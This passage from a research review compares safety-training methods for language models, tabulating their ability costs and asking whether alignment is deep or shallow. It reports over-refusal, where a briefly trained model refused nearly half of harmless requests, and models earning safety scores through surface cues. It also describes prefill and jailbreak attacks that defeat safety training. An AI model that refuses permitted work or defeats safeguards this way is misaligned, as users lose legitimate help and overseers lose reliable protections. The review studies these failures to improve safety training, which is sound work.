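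Ke and Fanti used 1,024 school maths problems with solutions as feedback while continuing to pretrain Qwen models on mathematical text. With the same training time as ordinary pretraining, this method raised accuracy on new problems from 19.2% to 22.7% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 59.0% for one with 4 billion, and from 65.3% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion. Replacing the real examples with random feedback lowered the 4-billion model's score to 54.3%, so the examples mattered. But after the researchers removed near-copies of test problems from the training text, the gain shrank to 0.8 points, less than the usual variation between runs. The smallest model also lost 3 points on general knowledge.

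The experiments covered maths, general knowledge, code and images, but not values. A developer could replace the maths problems with examples of good conduct, perhaps easy cases that people can judge reliably, but a flaw in a thousand such examples would affect the whole run. It is also unclear whether a one-step estimate that works for arithmetic would work for something like honesty.

### Comparing the remedies

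None of these methods needs people to label the model's answers during training, but they still depend on earlier human work, as the table shows. The changes in ability were measured on different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Main human input | Largest model | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | An existing safety data set and a few hundred examples of skills to protect | 8 billion parameters | −0.4 points in following instructions, −2.9 in general knowledge (7 billion) |
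| Rewriting | An existing safety data set | 32 billion | −8.3 points in reasoning (32 billion) |
| On-policy self-distillation | Requests sorted into harmful and harmless | 8 billion | −0.4 points in reasoning (average of five models) |
| *EOPSA* | Harmful requests and a description of what counts as a safety-related word | 32 billion | −1.1 to +0.1 points in reasoning (three smaller models) |
| *SAVeR²* | Sorted requests, scoring rules and general problems with known answers | 671 billion | −0.7 points on average (7 billion) |
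| V-pretraining | 1,024 maths problems with solutions | 7 billion | +0.9 points in maths (7 billion), no safety training |

Rewriting is the simplest option for a developer who already has a safety data set, but it leaves the largest loss of ability. Self-distillation looks more promising for reasoning models because it needs no example answers and the model loses little ability, even in the less favourable tests. Projection can be added to most kinds of training if the developer knows which skills to protect.

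### Deeper alignment or a thinner change?

A low alignment tax can mean that training changed very little. In one of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on DirectRefusal with a small low-rank addition lost no reasoning ability, but its scores on three safety tests were identical to the untrained model's, so the training had apparently done nothing.

A model's safety score can rise sharply even if the model learns little about what makes a request harmful. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised one model's average safety score from 38% to 89%. But the model then refused nearly half of the harmless requests in a test designed to look dangerous, so it had learned to refuse more than it had learned to recognise harm. In *EOPSA*, training on words that signal a check for risk, averaging less than one token per example, raised a small model's safety score from 54% to 89%.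 *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that such quick gains occur because models first learn surface cues, such as the format of a request or words like "exploit". Once these cues are enough to earn a good score, models have little pressure to learn what makes a request harmful.

Checking a model's reasoning as well as its answers gives a better idea of what it has learned. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for safety gave safe answers 99% of the time, but its reasoning correctly identified the risk only 27% of the time. With *SAVeR²*, the figures were 99% and 78%. The improvement is unsurprising because the method rewards this kind of reasoning, but it shows that two models with equally safe answers and similar general ability can reach those answers in very different ways.

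If a model's safety depended only on its opening words, an attacker could defeat it by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. After on-policy self-distillation, this attack never succeeded against two of Fu and colleagues' five models, so the change in those two models went beyond the first few words. But for the larger of the two, at least one human-written jailbreak still succeeded for 62% of the harmful behaviours tested.

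Ulurmak and Kurban also reach a mixed conclusion about the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some kinds of post-training change a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. The evidence fits the hypothesis in some models, but it doesn't show that safety is only a filter added to an otherwise unchanged system.

Nearly all the safety scores reported for these methods measure how a model responds to harmful or harmless requests. *SAVeR²* also tests moral reasoning. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, and a model trained on STAR-1 scored 69.2. The paper gives no score for the model before safety training, so these results don't show whether either kind of training improved its moral reasoning.
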